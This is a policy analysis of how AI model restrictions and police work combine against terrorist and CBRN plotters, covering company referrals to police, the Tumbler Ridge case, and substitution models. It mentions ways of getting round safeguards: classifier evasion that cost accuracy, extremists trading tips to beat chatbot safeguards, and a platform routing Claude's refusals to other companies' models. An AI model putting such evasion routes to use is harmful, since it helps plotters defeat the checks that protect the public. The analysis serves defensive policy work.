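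Developers would like to build a model whose refusals nobody could remove without ruining the model. Hadley thinks no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to do this.

### What an imperfect restriction costs an attacker

GAO's test suggests that safeguards add little delay to a conventional plot. Skilled testers ran into refusals and account suspensions but still had a plan in less than 12 hours, which is little time for an attacker who has months to prepare.

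Biology is different because evading a safeguard can make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of PhD-level science, Anthropic found that some ways of evading its classifiers cut the model's score from 74 per cent to as little as 32 per cent. The questions offer four choices, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Some methods did less damage, and Anthropic worries that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

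Wrong answers do more damage in laboratory work than in work on a screen, because a beginner may not discover the mistake until weeks of work have failed. In the Cambridge trial, the models' bad advice about materials contributed to many of the beginners' failures. A restriction that only makes a model less reliable can therefore still prevent an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan depends on ten pieces of advice. If each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. If each is 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance is about 11 per cent. A careful person could improve these odds by checking some of the advice elsewhere.

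The benefit depends on the user being unable to tell good advice from bad. A trained biologist would notice many of the errors and ask again. The scientists whose work Anthropic blocked in September could probably do this, so a filter that only made the answers worse would have hindered them much less than it would hinder Keller.

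## What AI companies can tell the police

A user who keeps rephrasing a blocked question may eventually get an answer, but if he is using a company's own service, he also leaves a written record. The company can read it, close his account and tell the police. For a plotter like Keller, who has confided in nobody, that report could be the first the police hear of him.

### How a referral works

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles users who may be breaking its rules. Suppose Keller spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about poisons and crowded places. Software scans conversations for signs of rule-breaking and flags his. A trained employee then reviews the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and his earlier behaviour, because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant. The employee can dismiss the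 case, find that Keller has broken the rules, or pass it on for closer review. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, and it may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones, though he can appeal.

Most cases end there. In a small number, staff investigate further and rate the risk against set criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. This standard suits a man who says he has bought a rifle better than one who expects to spend a year learning to make a poison. Keller's threat might be credible long before it was imminent. OpenAI says it applies the criteria flexibly and that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, which may allow it to report him earlier.

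The police then have to work out who the user is, whether he means it and whether he has broken a law. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police a user's conversations. It makes an exception when it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data could prevent the harm. It normally tells users before it hands over their data, but it may skip the warning in an emergency or when the law forbids one.

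OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier report by OpenAI show how often governments have asked.

| Type of request | Received July–December 2025 | Of those, OpenAI disclosed data | Received January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details without content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Government requests for account details nearly tripled in six months, so investigators are evidently learning to treat chatbot accounts as evidence. The figures don't show how many of these requests followed a referral from OpenAI.

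### What companies promise and what the law requires

OpenAI has published a threshold for telling the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic has not. Brinsa, a commentator on chatbots, complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit terrorist use of their products. These prohibitions let the companies close accounts but don't commit them to reporting anyone.

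A published threshold lets outsiders judge whether a company follows its own rule. It also gives a careful plotter some idea of what to avoid saying, though "imminent and credible" is too general to help much.

American law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It has no equivalent requirement for threats of violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota's law school, concludes that OpenAI did not break Canadian law by failing to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, and would not have broken American law either. The EU's Digital Services Act does require services that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as such a service.

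A wider legal duty would bring the police more reports, though not necessarily better ones. A company that could be fined for failing to report a threat, but not for a false alarm, would have good reason to report even doubtful cases.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and a person had reviewed it, but the company did not see "credible and imminent planning".

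About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting retold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies. The Peak, a newsletter summarising the same reporting, adds that the conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence, and that some employees thought they showed real intent.

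OpenAI discovered that the attacker had a second account only after the police released her name. Its ban had therefore closed only one of her accounts, and the company could no longer monitor her through it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the attack that officers had visited her family's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there, which their owner later got back. But the police did not know about her ChatGPT conversations.

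O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter and would now refer such an account to the police. The company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the threshold at which its software flags violent conversations. It also promised to report threats that name no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Canadian government had threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms, The Logic reported.

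A referral in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act, but nobody can say whether they would have used that time well. In Southport, police found the future killer on a bus with a knife and let him go. It is also hard to judge the old threshold from one case without knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published the number of accounts it bans for violence.

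### Reports that led to police action

The clearest success concerns a single intended victim. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a 25-year-old investment bank analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's safety systems detected the messages, and the FBI brought in local investigators. The investigators could also compare the messages with his conduct outside the chat. They said he had been stalking her, calling from different numbers and contacting her on social media. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, including two years with an electronic tag. The court also barred him from contacting her or possessing weapons.

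Anthropic's reports have had less certain results. In October 2026, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman at home after she told Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its staff read them before the company told the police. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cautioned at the time that the story rested on the arrest report and that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

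On a Friday in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, so he would have had four days to act if he had been serious. He later told a reporter that he had been joking, and nobody had arrested him by early September. Anthropic said its process had worked as intended.

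The Montreal case is harder to learn from because police have released few details. They arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive, and they allege that he used AI in the possible planning, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). It is unclear whether an AI company alerted them.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company did not say where they went, what came of them or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. ICCT found about a dozen terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Unless many more remain secret, most of OpenAI's referrals must concern other dangers, such as threats against partners, classmates or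 public figures. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027, with anonymised examples.

None of the publicly known referrals concerns a CBRN weapon. The users in these cases talked about guns or killing plainly enough to alarm a stranger.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Skilled people working on dangerous subjects leave a different kind of record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five biology cases that led Anthropic to warn about weapons research. Anthropic closed the accounts it identified in these cases, but its filters had not stopped all the work beforehand.

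In one case, the filters blocked a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. In another, a scientist planning bird-flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters limited him to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical work. The other three researchers got further. One used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two worked on toxins largely unhindered. Anthropic designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, but the toxin researchers were experts investigating new compounds that could become painkillers or poisons.

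Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account. In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Six more cases concerned conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Claude helped users in Russia write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without a person's approval. Users in China got help with an anti-torpedo system and with software for suppressing air defences. In two of the six cases, the users were gathering intelligence or buying parts, not designing anything. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026)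 recounts that the group in Yemen, which was developing missile guidance software, test-fired a rocket that apparently failed and went back to Claude to find out why. That title makes a stronger claim than Anthropic, which says its biology cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these projects, adjusted its safeguards and passed intelligence to governments and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It had little reason to expect arrests, because most of the users appeared to work for, or sell to, their own country's armed forces or state institutions. Such information is more useful to intelligence agencies than to police.

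Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since skilled users can make dangerous work look like medicine. A referral system that relies on stated intentions will therefore work best against the least capable plotters. Reviewers are more likely to detect skilled plotters if they know who the users are and can follow their projects over time. This is why Anthropic wants to keep some record of use and offer its strongest biology abilities only through trusted access.

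### Proposals to share what companies learn

Plotters use more than one company's models, so researchers have proposed ways for companies to share what they know. ICCT's October review also cites research showing that extremists trade tips for getting past chatbots' safeguards. A company that finds one of these methods could warn its rivals before extremists use it on their models too.

In August, Heath proposed a dedicated channel for this. It might sit inside the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group to which nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies belong. The forum already runs a database of digital fingerprints that helps its members recognise known terrorist images and videos. Such fingerprints are easily defeated by AI-generated media, and the database was not designed to record how people misuse a chatbot. Heath's channel would collect reports of misuse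 from AI companies, platforms and governments, check them and send the results back to those who need them. Heath also wants regular tests of how terrorists could exploit the most advanced models, and permanent staff for the subject in government AI institutes. (Heath runs a company that turns such tests into policy, and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic.)

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also calls for governments to share intelligence with AI developers. An agency may know that a particular group is looking for a chemist, while a developer has the group's conversations with its model but no reason to connect them.

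Sharing methods is fairly easy to defend because descriptions of methods don't identify anyone. But it would do little to stop someone banned by one company from opening an account with another. Catching that person would require companies to share names, and a mistaken ban could then follow an innocent person to every service, including ones that had never seen the original conversation and could not judge an appeal.

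### Privacy, weak tips and models nobody watches

Many users first learned in August 2025 that OpenAI reads some conversations and may call the police. The disclosure was deep in a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai described the anger that followed. Critics cited in Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* doubted that reviewers would judge accurately. They feared that pranksters could type threats in someone else's name to send armed police to that person's home. They also pointed out that armed officers can make a mental-health crisis worse, and gave the example of a man police had killed earlier that year during a psychosis linked to AI.

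A company can sometimes alert someone other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, if they have linked their account to the teenager's. A parent is less likely than an armed officer to frighten a teenager who was only venting. But the notifications don't cover adults or teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's.

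Too many weak tips would overwhelm the police, because plotters are so rare that even a good filter flags mostly harmless people. Human reviewers seem to have kept the number of tips manageable so far. If police spent four hours checking each referral, 200 referrals a quarter would occupy about two officers. If OpenAI reported threats of violence as often as it reports child abuse material, the same checks would occupy about 560 officers. A lower threshold for referrals might have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but nobody outside the company knows whether it would have meant 50 more referrals a quarter or 50,000.

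Referrals may also drive people to services that never make them. Readers of press coverage such as Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), on the Lee County arrest, now know that someone at the company may be reading users' conversations. A careful plotter can switch to an open-weight model. In Anthropic's grant-application case, the filters blocked requests from a platform serving dozens of scientists, and the platform's operator had other companies' models answer the questions that Claude refused.

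The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a plotter who reads the news and plans around it would probably never have typed "I have a new gun" into a chatbot. The careless and impulsive users who remain include many of the people who carry out ordinary attacks. The lost users who matter most are the rare capable plotters and the troubled people who might have been steered towards help if they had kept talking.

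### Refusing early or watching longer

A plotter learns from a refusal that the company guards the subject, and from a ban that it has noticed him. He may then stop communicating, destroy evidence, move to another service or attack sooner. If the company lets him carry on, the police may learn his target and real name, but he may also get help he could not have found elsewhere.

Undercover officers face a similar choice, but they have the advantage of controlling the goods. The agent who met Van Crocker could arrest him seconds after handing them over. A company can't take back an answer once the user has read it, but it can withhold the dangerous part and keep the conversation going. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs, and Anthropic passes some flagged biology questions to a model with less knowledge.

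An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a company bans plotters as soon as it spots them, the police catch 30 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of the rest carry out an attack. Overall, 3.5 per cent of the plotters succeed. Now suppose the company watches them for another month first. The police catch 60 per cent, but the model's help in the meantime doubles the others' chance of success to 10 per cent. Then 4 per cent succeed, slightly more than with an immediate ban. If the company watches but keeps refusing dangerous questions, and the chance of success stays at 5 per cent, only 2 per cent succeed.

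The example fits a slow plot that depends on technical help, such as Keller's. It fits a shooting badly, because a man who already has a gun needs nothing more from the chatbot and could attack during a month of monitoring. The company should report him first and deal with evidence later. In Keller's case, it could refuse to answer, tell the police and leave the account open until the police decide what to do.

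OpenAI's rules mostly favour acting early. It aims to ban offenders immediately, and in October it said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this keeps happening. Acting early may be right for a lonely teenager who is becoming fixated on violence, especially as research cited by ICCT suggests that chatbots' design tends to reinforce radicalisation. It is less clearly right for someone planning an attack, because he learns that he has attracted attention and may come back. The operator Anthropic banned in May regained access within days.

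Police who asked a company to keep a user's account open and report what it found would probably need a warrant, because American courts can treat a private business that searches at the government's request as a government agent. Getting a warrant could cause a dangerous delay in an urgent case, but in a slower one it would let a judge review a decision that company staff now make alone.

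## Whether the two defences add up or replace each other

When an AI company refers a user to the police, its monitoring helps detectives by giving them a name they would not otherwise have had. Other model restrictions may not help detectives, or may drive plotters out of their sight. These effects determine how much a country that is strong in one defence still gains from spending on the other.

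### The simple case

Suppose plotters would do 100 units of harm in a decade if nobody stopped them, and call this amount K. Model restrictions stop a share m of the plots, and police stop a share a. If each defence works equally well on every plotter and neither affects the other, then

remaining harm = K × (1 − m) × (1 − a)

With no police work, a restriction that stops half the plots cuts the harm from 100 units to 50. If the police already stop half the plots, the same restriction cuts the harm from 50 units to 25, so it prevents 25 units instead of 50. It still stops half of the remaining plots, but there are half as many of them.

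Economists call two things substitutes when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other less valuable, and complements when it makes the extra unit more valuable. The two defences are substitutes in this simple case, but each can still be worthwhile, since 25 units of harm may be well worth preventing.

The formula has to be applied to one kind of attack at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police stop 70 per cent of gun plots but only 10 per cent of plots by quiet loners to make a pathogen. For every 100 units of harm that each kind of plot would cause without the police, a restriction that halved the pathogen plots would prevent 45. One that halved the gun plots would prevent 15, though it is doubtful that such a restriction exists. A good police record against gunmen and bombers is therefore a poor reason to think that restrictions on AI help with biology are unnecessary.

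### When the same people get past both

The formula assumes that a plotter who gets past one defence is no more likely than anyone else to get past the other. But a cautious plotter who avoids company chatbots probably also avoids boasting to his friends. Suppose that 80 of 100 plotters are careless and 20 are careful, and that each defence stops 60 per cent of the careless ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones.

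| Plotters | At the start | After model restrictions | After police work as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80 | 32 | 12.8 |
| Careful | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 29 |

Each defence stops half the plotters on its own, but 29 per cent get past both, compared with the 25 per cent the formula predicts. Adding the second defence therefore stops 21 more plots in every 100 instead of 25, so the two are closer substitutes than they first seemed. Careful plotters make up a fifth of the original group but more than half of those who remain.

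The error grows if careful plotters are also more dangerous. If each careful plotter would do ten times as much harm as a careless one, the 100 plotters would do 280 units of harm with no defences, 212 with one and about 175 with both. Together, the defences would stop 71 per cent of the plots but only 38 per cent of the harm.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two defences together stop far more plotters when they fail against different people than when they fail against the same people. Suppose half of all plotters talk freely to friends but run their own AI models, and the other half confide only in a company's chatbot. If police stop 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, and the company's safeguards stop 10 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second, each defence stops half of all plotters, but only 9 per cent get past both.

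Whether the two defences add up or replace each other probably depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes several kinds. Organised groups can pool the skills and equipment needed to use a model's information, but any member might inform on them. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, which a restriction can withhold, but the police have fewer signs to notice. Against these two kinds of attacker, one defence is often strong where the other is weak. Insiders can get past checks on a model's users, and one like Ivins gives the police almost nothing to notice, so strengthening either defence would do little to stop him.

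### When one defence feeds the other

A blocked request can produce a tip to the police, so restricting a model can also make them more effective. The simple formula leaves this out.

Suppose the police would stop 30 of 100 plots without any tips from AI companies. A restriction that stops half of all plots would then prevent 35 of the remaining 70. If tips from blocked requests raise the police's share to 50 per cent, only 25 plots remain, so the restriction has prevented 45. The defences are still substitutes, because the restriction would have prevented 50 without any police. They become complements only if the tips raise the police's share above 60 per cent. In general, when a restriction stops half of all plots, its tips have to more than double the police's success rate for the two defences to be complements.

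Doubling the share of plots that police stop is hard where they already stop many. It is easier where they stop only 5 per cent, because the tips then need to raise that share only above 10 per cent. The two defences are therefore most likely to strengthen each other against plotters like Keller, whom detectives would otherwise miss. The known referrals don't yet test this, because they concern guns and threats.

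A restriction can help the police even if the company never calls them. A plotter refused by a chatbot may look for a human helper, who may turn out to be an informant. The refusal may also slow him down. At the 5 per cent monthly risk of accidental discovery used earlier, stretching a plot from three months to a year raises the chance of accidental discovery from 14 to 46 per cent, even if the restriction never makes anyone give up. Police work can also help developers, since a plotter's seized computer may show which of their filters failed.

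But restrictions can deprive the police of information. If a ban sends a user to a model on his own computer, no provider can report him. Suppose this lowers the share of plots the police stop from 30 to 20 per cent. The restriction would then stop 30 additional plots instead of 35.

The strength of these effects is mostly guesswork. In *Prevention of Terrorism*, Gupta, Starr and colleagues (2020) reviewed 91 papers by specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run their operations. They sorted the papers by seven tasks, including intelligence, screening and interdiction, and drew the tasks as parts of a connected system. They found no paper that focused on coordinating the tasks.

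### When attackers switch

A plotter who meets a barrier may try another way, and the simple formula counts him as stopped. Suppose a share s of the plotters blocked by a restriction switch to something else, and each does h times the harm of his original plan. Then

remaining harm = K × (1 − a) × (1 − m × (1 − s × h))

If a blocked plotter switches to an equally good model, h, the harm of his new plan relative to the old one, is 1. If a restriction blocks half of all plotters and 60 per cent of the blocked plotters find such a model, it prevents only 20 per cent of the harm. If a plotter gives up on a pathogen and buys a gun, h might be 0.01 and the switch adds little to the total. A restriction does more harm than good if s × h is greater than 1, where s is the share of blocked plotters who switch. This would happen if, for example, half of them switched and did more than twice the damage.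 That is hard to imagine for a pathogen plot but easy to imagine for a clumsy chemical one. Simpler weapons also take less time to prepare, which gives the police less time to notice.

Economists usually explain switching by assuming that attackers have limited resources. In the model in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), a terrorist group divides a limited stock of people and money between two target countries so that the last unit used in each brings the same payoff. When one country guards itself better, attacks there bring a lower payoff, and the group moves some of its effort to the other. Action against the group itself, such as arresting members or infiltrating it, shrinks the stock, so attacks fall in both countries.

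This is the actor-first argument in mathematical form, but action against a group can provoke its sympathisers. After American planes bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average. An air raid is very different from a quiet arrest, though. The budget also describes an organisation better than it describes Keller, because an arrest ends his plot rather than reducing his resources by a tenth.

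In the same model, one country's defences push attackers towards the other country, which makes the other's defences more valuable. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. As Claude becomes harder to misuse, a determined user has more reason to try Grok, so better filters on Grok become more valuable. Different companies' restrictions can therefore be complements even where restrictions and police work are substitutes.

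### What metal detectors did

The best evidence on whether attackers switch methods comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In an early study, the economist William Landes estimated that without the detectors the United States would have had at least 2.7 more hijackings every quarter. His estimate covered only hijackings, so it could not show whether attackers had turned to something else.

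Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether the pattern of international terrorist attacks shifted when each of six policies began. They used quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. Their statistical method lets the number of each type depend on the recent numbers of all the others, so that a fall in hijackings can show up later as a rise in kidnappings. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Similarly, after embassies strengthened their security, attackers killed more diplomats outside the walls.

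*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reports that hijackings fell by just over twelve a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about four a quarter at first and just over five in the longer run. By those figures, other hostage-taking replaced a third or more of the hijackings prevented. A later version of the analysis found that incidents in which someone was killed or hurt rose by 8.83 a quarter in the short run and 12.38 in the long run, apparently because hijackings in those years seldom hurt anyone and the kidnappings that replaced them often did. In the formula, s was well below 1 but h was high.

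Hijackers also found ways around the metal detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a revival of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers carried plastic guns or bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable. A barrier that never changes becomes less effective as attackers adapt, and AI developers have found the same with their filters.

Researchers have since given several reasons for caution about these figures. For *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with at least moderate rigour. They combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically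 significant. That total counts a hijacking that everyone survives the same as a bombing, so it can't show whether the detectors saved lives. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so the total partly counts the same evidence more than once.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) posed a sharper challenge in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and, for the 828 before 1986 with fuller records, measured how the time between attempts changed after each new policy. Metal detectors and police at the checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not those by terrorists.

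If that is right, the extra kidnappings are hard to explain. Many hijackers of the period wanted to get to Cuba, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count a flight diverted there for asylum as an international terrorist incident. Someone hijacking a plane to reach Cuba has no reason to take up kidnapping when he can't get a gun on board. Some of the apparent switching may therefore be two separate trends, in which asylum-seekers gave up hijacking and terrorists took more hostages for other reasons. On the other hand, a fall too small to be statistically significant may still have been real, and Enders and Sandler's embassy result doesn't depend on hijackers. It seems safe to say that some terrorists switch, but not that a third of them do.

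Dugan and colleagues also found that successful hijackings that came close together led to more attempts, while failed ones did not. They cite an earlier study in which each successful hijacking for transport in the United States from 1968 to 1972 prompted an average of 0.75 further attempts. A barrier that makes attacks fail may therefore prevent imitations too. The first successful AI-assisted poisoning might attract imitators in the same way, though nobody can know that yet.

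Whether attackers switch also depends on which defences they can see. Airport passengers can see the metal detector and chatbot users can see a refusal, but an informant stays hidden until the arrest. This secrecy gives police work an advantage, although governments can't always use it well. Gupta, Starr and colleagues describe one mathematical study that recommends letting attackers see the defences, and another, which shares an author with the first, that finds secrecy and deception more cost-effective over repeated attacks.

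The effect of infiltration and foiled plots is harder to measure. Gaibulloev and Sandler think such work can be quite effective, but say nobody can test it rigorously because no global dataset records it. Switching after a barrier goes up is easy to count, but a plot that ends in an arrest doesn't show up as a rise or fall in attacks. As a result, economists have documented the weaknesses of barriers much better than the strengths or weaknesses of detective work.

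### Poisons and explosives

Controls on poisons and explosive ingredients are a closer comparison than airport security, since they deny a plotter something he needs, as a model's refusal does. The evidence on them is thinner and mostly consists of single cases. The criminal group in Hawaii that released fumigant in nightclubs got around limits on the chemical's supply by burgling other pest-control firms, which is like trying a second chatbot after the first refuses. The Sydney cell instead switched to a different weapon and later switched back.

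Of the 32 abandoned CBRN plots in START's data, 12 (37.5 per cent) were followed by a conventional plot, which gives a rough idea of how often plotters change weapons. Plotters drop a plan for many reasons besides a seller's refusal, so this is only an indication of s. If s were about 37.5 per cent and the conventional attack did a fifth of the harm originally planned, switching would cancel only 7.5 per cent of a restriction's benefit (0.375 × 0.2). It would cancel the whole benefit only if the replacement attacks were about 2.7 times as harmful as the CBRN plots. That is conceivable for a crude chemical plot, given how few people CBRN attacks have killed, but absurd for a contagious disease. The case for restricting help with crude poisons is therefore weaker than the case for restricting help with pathogens, even if both restrictions work equally well.

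### Describing the attacker before testing the model

All three corrections depend on who the attacker is. Averages for m and a hide the differences between a careful plotter, one who would set off a tip, and one who would switch to an alternative. Zhang proposes that developers write down six attributes of the attacker before they test a model, which is one way to replace the averages.

Each attribute has four or five levels, some of which Zhang bases on past attacks. The levels for money are based on 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. The levels for time are based on 272 American cases with usable dates. A quarter of the plotters prepared for 20 days or less, half for 95 days or less, and a quarter for more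 than 285 days. Karnofsky's imagined attacker, with $50,000 and six months, would have had as much money as almost any of the European plotters and more time than most of the American ones.

Zhang considers a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology. He works alone, uses a shared university laboratory and has spent several months on his plan, but has less than $1,000. Testing whether a model can teach biology to second-year undergraduates would reveal little about how much it could help him, because he already knows the biology. Zhang would test whether the model helps someone with a doctorate to plan and organise a long project.

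Changing the test also changes which restrictions to choose. Refusing to explain basic concepts might stop Keller, who has never studied biology, but would hardly slow the researcher. Limiting help with extended planning, or using monitoring that detects when his questions drift from his official project, would matter more for him. Those measures would also burden honest scientists more, which is a reason to apply them only if people like him make up a real part of the danger.

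One of Zhang's scores shows how much can depend on a single attribute. Zhang gives the researcher the second level for technical skill, at which a person can run and control his own AI model, but according to the written description he has little experience beyond ordinary consumer chatbots. If the description is right, a company can refuse him, watch him and report him. If the score is right, he can download an open-weight model and the company can do none of these things. So m for him could be high or close to zero.

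The profiles can also help estimate a, the police's share, which Zhang doesn't discuss. Any member of a group of five might inform on the others. A plotter with money to spend may make purchases that a seller notices, and one who needs a year has more time to be exposed by accident. An intelligence service could use the same profile as a developer to estimate its own chances of stopping the same person. Comparing the two estimates would show where both defences are weak.

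In the example of careless and careful plotters, a developer that tested its safeguards only on careless people would report that they stop 60 per cent of plots. That figure would be right for most plotters but badly wrong for the careful ones, who matter most. If the developer writes down the attacker profile before testing, outsiders can spot this mistake more easily. Zhang compares the idea to medical trials, where researchers register their plans before they see the results. He suggests that independent auditors check the profiles and keep a public register of which kinds of attacker each model has been tested against.

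The profiles are less useful for predicting how attackers will adapt when blocked, because they describe an attacker at one moment. A blocked plotter may recruit a helper, save more money or settle for a knife. Zhang allows a profile to cover a range of levels, which accounts for gaining a helper or more money but not for switching to a knife.

Participation is a more immediate problem. Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Their models are among those a plotter would likely turn to after being refused elsewhere.

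## Where the next unit of money does most good

Both defences are most likely to miss a lone attacker working quietly on a contagious agent. In 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to estimate how dangerous such people are, and how much more dangerous strong AI help would make them. He counted groups of up to five people as lone actors if they take no orders from a larger organisation, and defined an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He left out chemical weapons, anthrax, and attacks by states or large groups, so he treats his figures as a lower bound on the danger from AI in biology.

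### A product of six factors

Righetti multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police
- the rate at which such people decide to try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
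- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for biology PhDs, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. This table gives his central figures, with their product in the last row.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (per cent) | 20, or 40 with AI | 1, or 11 with AI | 0.05, or 1 with AI |
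| Would get past practical obstacles (per cent) | 65 | 26 | 26 |
| Would try in a given year (per million) | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |
| Releases that become epidemics (per cent) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (per cent) | 0.12, or 0.23 with AI | 0.03, or 0.69 with AI | 0.005, or 0.21 with AI |

Without AI, 20 million graduates × 0.01 × 0.26 gives 52,000 capable people. If 0.03 in every million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.16 per cent. One release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.03 per cent.

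The three groups together come to about 0.15 per cent a year without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. Righetti also ran simulations in which each factor varied across its plausible range, and these gave 0.15 and 1.0 per cent. He puts the average epidemic at 2.5 million deaths. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and he values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. (Multiplying 2.5 million by 1 per cent would give 25,000. His figure is lower apparently because he reports the middle result of his simulations, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average above the middle.)

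In the study, "with AI" means that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to complete the laboratory work in a three-month trial, and that graduates using it write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The Cambridge trial of mid-2025 models found nothing like that gain in the laboratory, so the figure of 12,000 deaths applies only if later models meet both conditions. It also assumes that nobody adds safeguards.

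AI changes both the number of dangerous people and who they are. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. With AI, most of the remaining risk comes from graduates, who outnumber PhDs by more than 100 to one.

### How firm the estimate is

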